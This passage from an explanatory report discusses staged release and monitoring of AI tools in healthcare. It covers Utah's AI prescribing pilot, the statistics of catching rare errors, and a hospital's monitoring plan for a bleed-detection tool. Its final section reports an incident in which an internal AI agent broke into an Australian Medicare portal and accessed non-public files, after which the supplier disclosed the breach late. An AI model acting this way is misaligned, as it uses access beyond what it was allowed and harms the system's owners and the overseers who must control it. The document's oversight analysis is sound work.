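In a staged release, people rely on a system only as far as the evidence justifies so far, and supervision becomes lighter as the evidence grows. In October 2026 the US state of Utah began a pilot in which software from a company called Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. The software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

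1. A physician reviews and approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), differs in some details. It mentions two physicians in the first stage and, in the third, a monthly sample of 10% plus every case that involved a side effect or that the software passed to a person. To move up a stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval.

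If all of the first 100 cases are faultless, the 3/*n* rule excludes an error rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. With 500 faultless cases, that falls to about 0.6%. For minor errors in acne treatment, this is quite reassuring. It's much less so for rare, serious ones, such as mistaking a dangerous condition for acne:

| True rate of a serious error | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
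|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A product that seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 would therefore probably pass the requirement of no serious adverse events. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 patients without a case. The table's figures also depend on somebody noticing every error. According to the company, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so a harm that takes three months to appear could go uncounted until the third stage, when physicians check far fewer cases.

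The agreement target is weaker than it looks. With exactly 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The physician and the software can also agree on a wrong choice. A physician who sees the software's choice first may go along with it, as the hospital's doctors often do. Some disagreements, though, aren't errors. The State of Utah reports that in early data from a separate pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

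The renewal pilot also had a problem with pooled results. One company could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, even for drugs the software had hardly handled. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 separately. If a group's 250 prescriptions contain no errors, its error rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

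Passing a stage is not official approval of the product. Utah's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), disclaims state endorsement of the technology and forbids advertising that implies it. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the software's output. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the product is a medical device that needs federal review. A patient who hears only that Utah "authorised" the app could easily trust it more than the state intends.

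The hospital couldn't copy the Utah rule exactly, because a tool that misses 4% of bleeds has less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 of them without a miss. It could use these stages instead:

- **The tool runs, but doctors don't see its output.** After 100 bleeds, or about ten weeks, the hospital can compare the tool's misses with the four it expects. This stage shows nothing about reliance.
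- **Doctors use the tool, and a second doctor who can't see its output reads every unflagged scan.** The second reading shows how often the first doctor accepted a wrong all-clear, in time to help the patient. With the present screen, the department would miss bleeds at a rate of between about 6 and 9 a year, depending on whether the same bleeds are hard for both doctors.
- **The second doctor reads a random tenth of the unflagged scans.** The first doctor would accept about eight wrong all-clears a year, and the sample would include fewer than one of them.

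The second stage takes too much time to continue indefinitely. Reading about 9,000 unflagged scans a year, at two minutes each, would take about 300 hours. But running it for only six months would include only about ten of the tool's misses, and if doctors caught six of them, the true rate at which they catch such misses could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. So the hospital still needs its separate test on 100 missed bleeds. The staged release is better for catching gross failures and for showing whether doctors behave on the ward as they did in the test.

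### What to monitor, and when to stop

Chance and colleagues report the view that nobody can fully verify a complex, highly automated system at the design stage, so some checking has to continue while it runs. For the scan tool, that could mean the following:

| Goal | What to monitor | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Missed bleeds in each patient group, counted from later scans and records | A rising total, or a group that does worse than it did without the tool |
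| Safety | The tool's misses on a fixed set of old scans, after every update | Clearly more misses than the previous version |
| Safety | Unflagged scans that wait more than an hour | Any increase, especially at night |
| Reliance | The share of the tool's misses that doctors catch, and of correct flags they dismiss | Less than half caught, or more than 1% dismissed |
| Reliance | How often doctors override the tool, and how long they spend on unflagged scans | A sudden fall in either |
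| Trust | What doctors say they would leave to the tool, and how often and why they turn it off | Doctors who say the tool can rule out bleeding, or who turn it off more often |
| Trust | How quickly the supplier reports faults | More than a week from discovery |

An override rate is ambiguous on its own. With the present screen, doctors override the tool on about 17 of 500 bleeds a year, catching 12 of its misses and wrongly dismissing 4.8 correct flags. With the redesigned screen, they would override it on 2, because they would have almost stopped checking it, but a manager might think the tool had improved. The hospital therefore has to find out which overrides were right. That takes weeks, but the hospital can spot a sudden fall in the rate at once and use it to decide where to look.

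Missed bleeds matter most, but counting them is a slow way to detect a problem. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever it misses five or more in a month. With 12.8 missed bleeds a year, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one month in 200. But if an update doubled the tool's misses, raising the department's total to 20.6 a year, the chance of an investigation within a year would still be less than one in three.

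Rerunning old scans is much faster and puts no patient at risk. The hospital could keep 500 scans with known bleeds, never show them to the supplier, and refuse any update that misses 30 or more. That would stop about 96% of updates that had doubled the miss rate, but only about 2% of those that had left it at 4%. The test wouldn't detect a problem with a new make of scanner, or with the doctors, so the slower measures are still necessary.

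Some events should stop use of a system the first time they happen. If the doctor's list ever shows an unprocessed scan as negative, the assurance case was wrong to rule that out. Until someone finds the fault, doctors should read every scan as if the tool had never seen it.

For most other problems, the hospital has to consider what would replace the tool before halting it, as it does with a veto. If an update doubled the tool's misses, doctors using the present screen would still miss fewer bleeds than doctors with no tool, so the hospital should return to the previous version instead of turning the tool off. But doctors using the redesigned screen would then miss more bleeds than they would without the tool.

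Monitoring can also discourage caution, and Utah's rules for its pilots address this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to count it as a success when the software hands a difficult case to a person, and says its agreements give companies no incentive to do so less often. Companies report every month, and the office checks the main figures itself. A pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and the office can end an agreement at any time. Utah's Medical Board has still raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised. The office presents this as part of how the arrangement should work, since the board is well placed to notice where oversight is weak.

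### When the supplier learns of a failure first

The hospital can't monitor everything itself, so it depends on the supplier to report what it finds. Such reports can come late, as OpenAI's did after an incident in Australia in 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor.

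Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents the government released to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare 29 days after that, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office. By comparison, New York's deadline for reporting critical incidents will be 72 hours, though a breach like this might not count as one.

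Much of the anger was about the delay. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident gave it another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

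Nobody measured Australians' trust in OpenAI before and after, and Albanese also called the breach itself unacceptable, so we can't say exactly how much of the damage came from the delay. Still, on OpenAI's account the agent did little direct harm. The late report gave people a separate reason for distrust, because it raised the question of what else the company might not have disclosed. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the breach was evidence about OpenAI's ability to control its agents, and the 29-day delay about its integrity.

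The hospital's requirement that the supplier report any rise in the miss rate within a week of discovery would have covered the 29 days. It wouldn't have covered the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because it applies only once the supplier has discovered a rise. The contract should therefore also state how often the supplier must check, perhaps every month, and name the person at the hospital who receives the report. The hospital should not count reported faults against the supplier when renewing the contract, because the supplier could then improve its record by checking less thoroughly.
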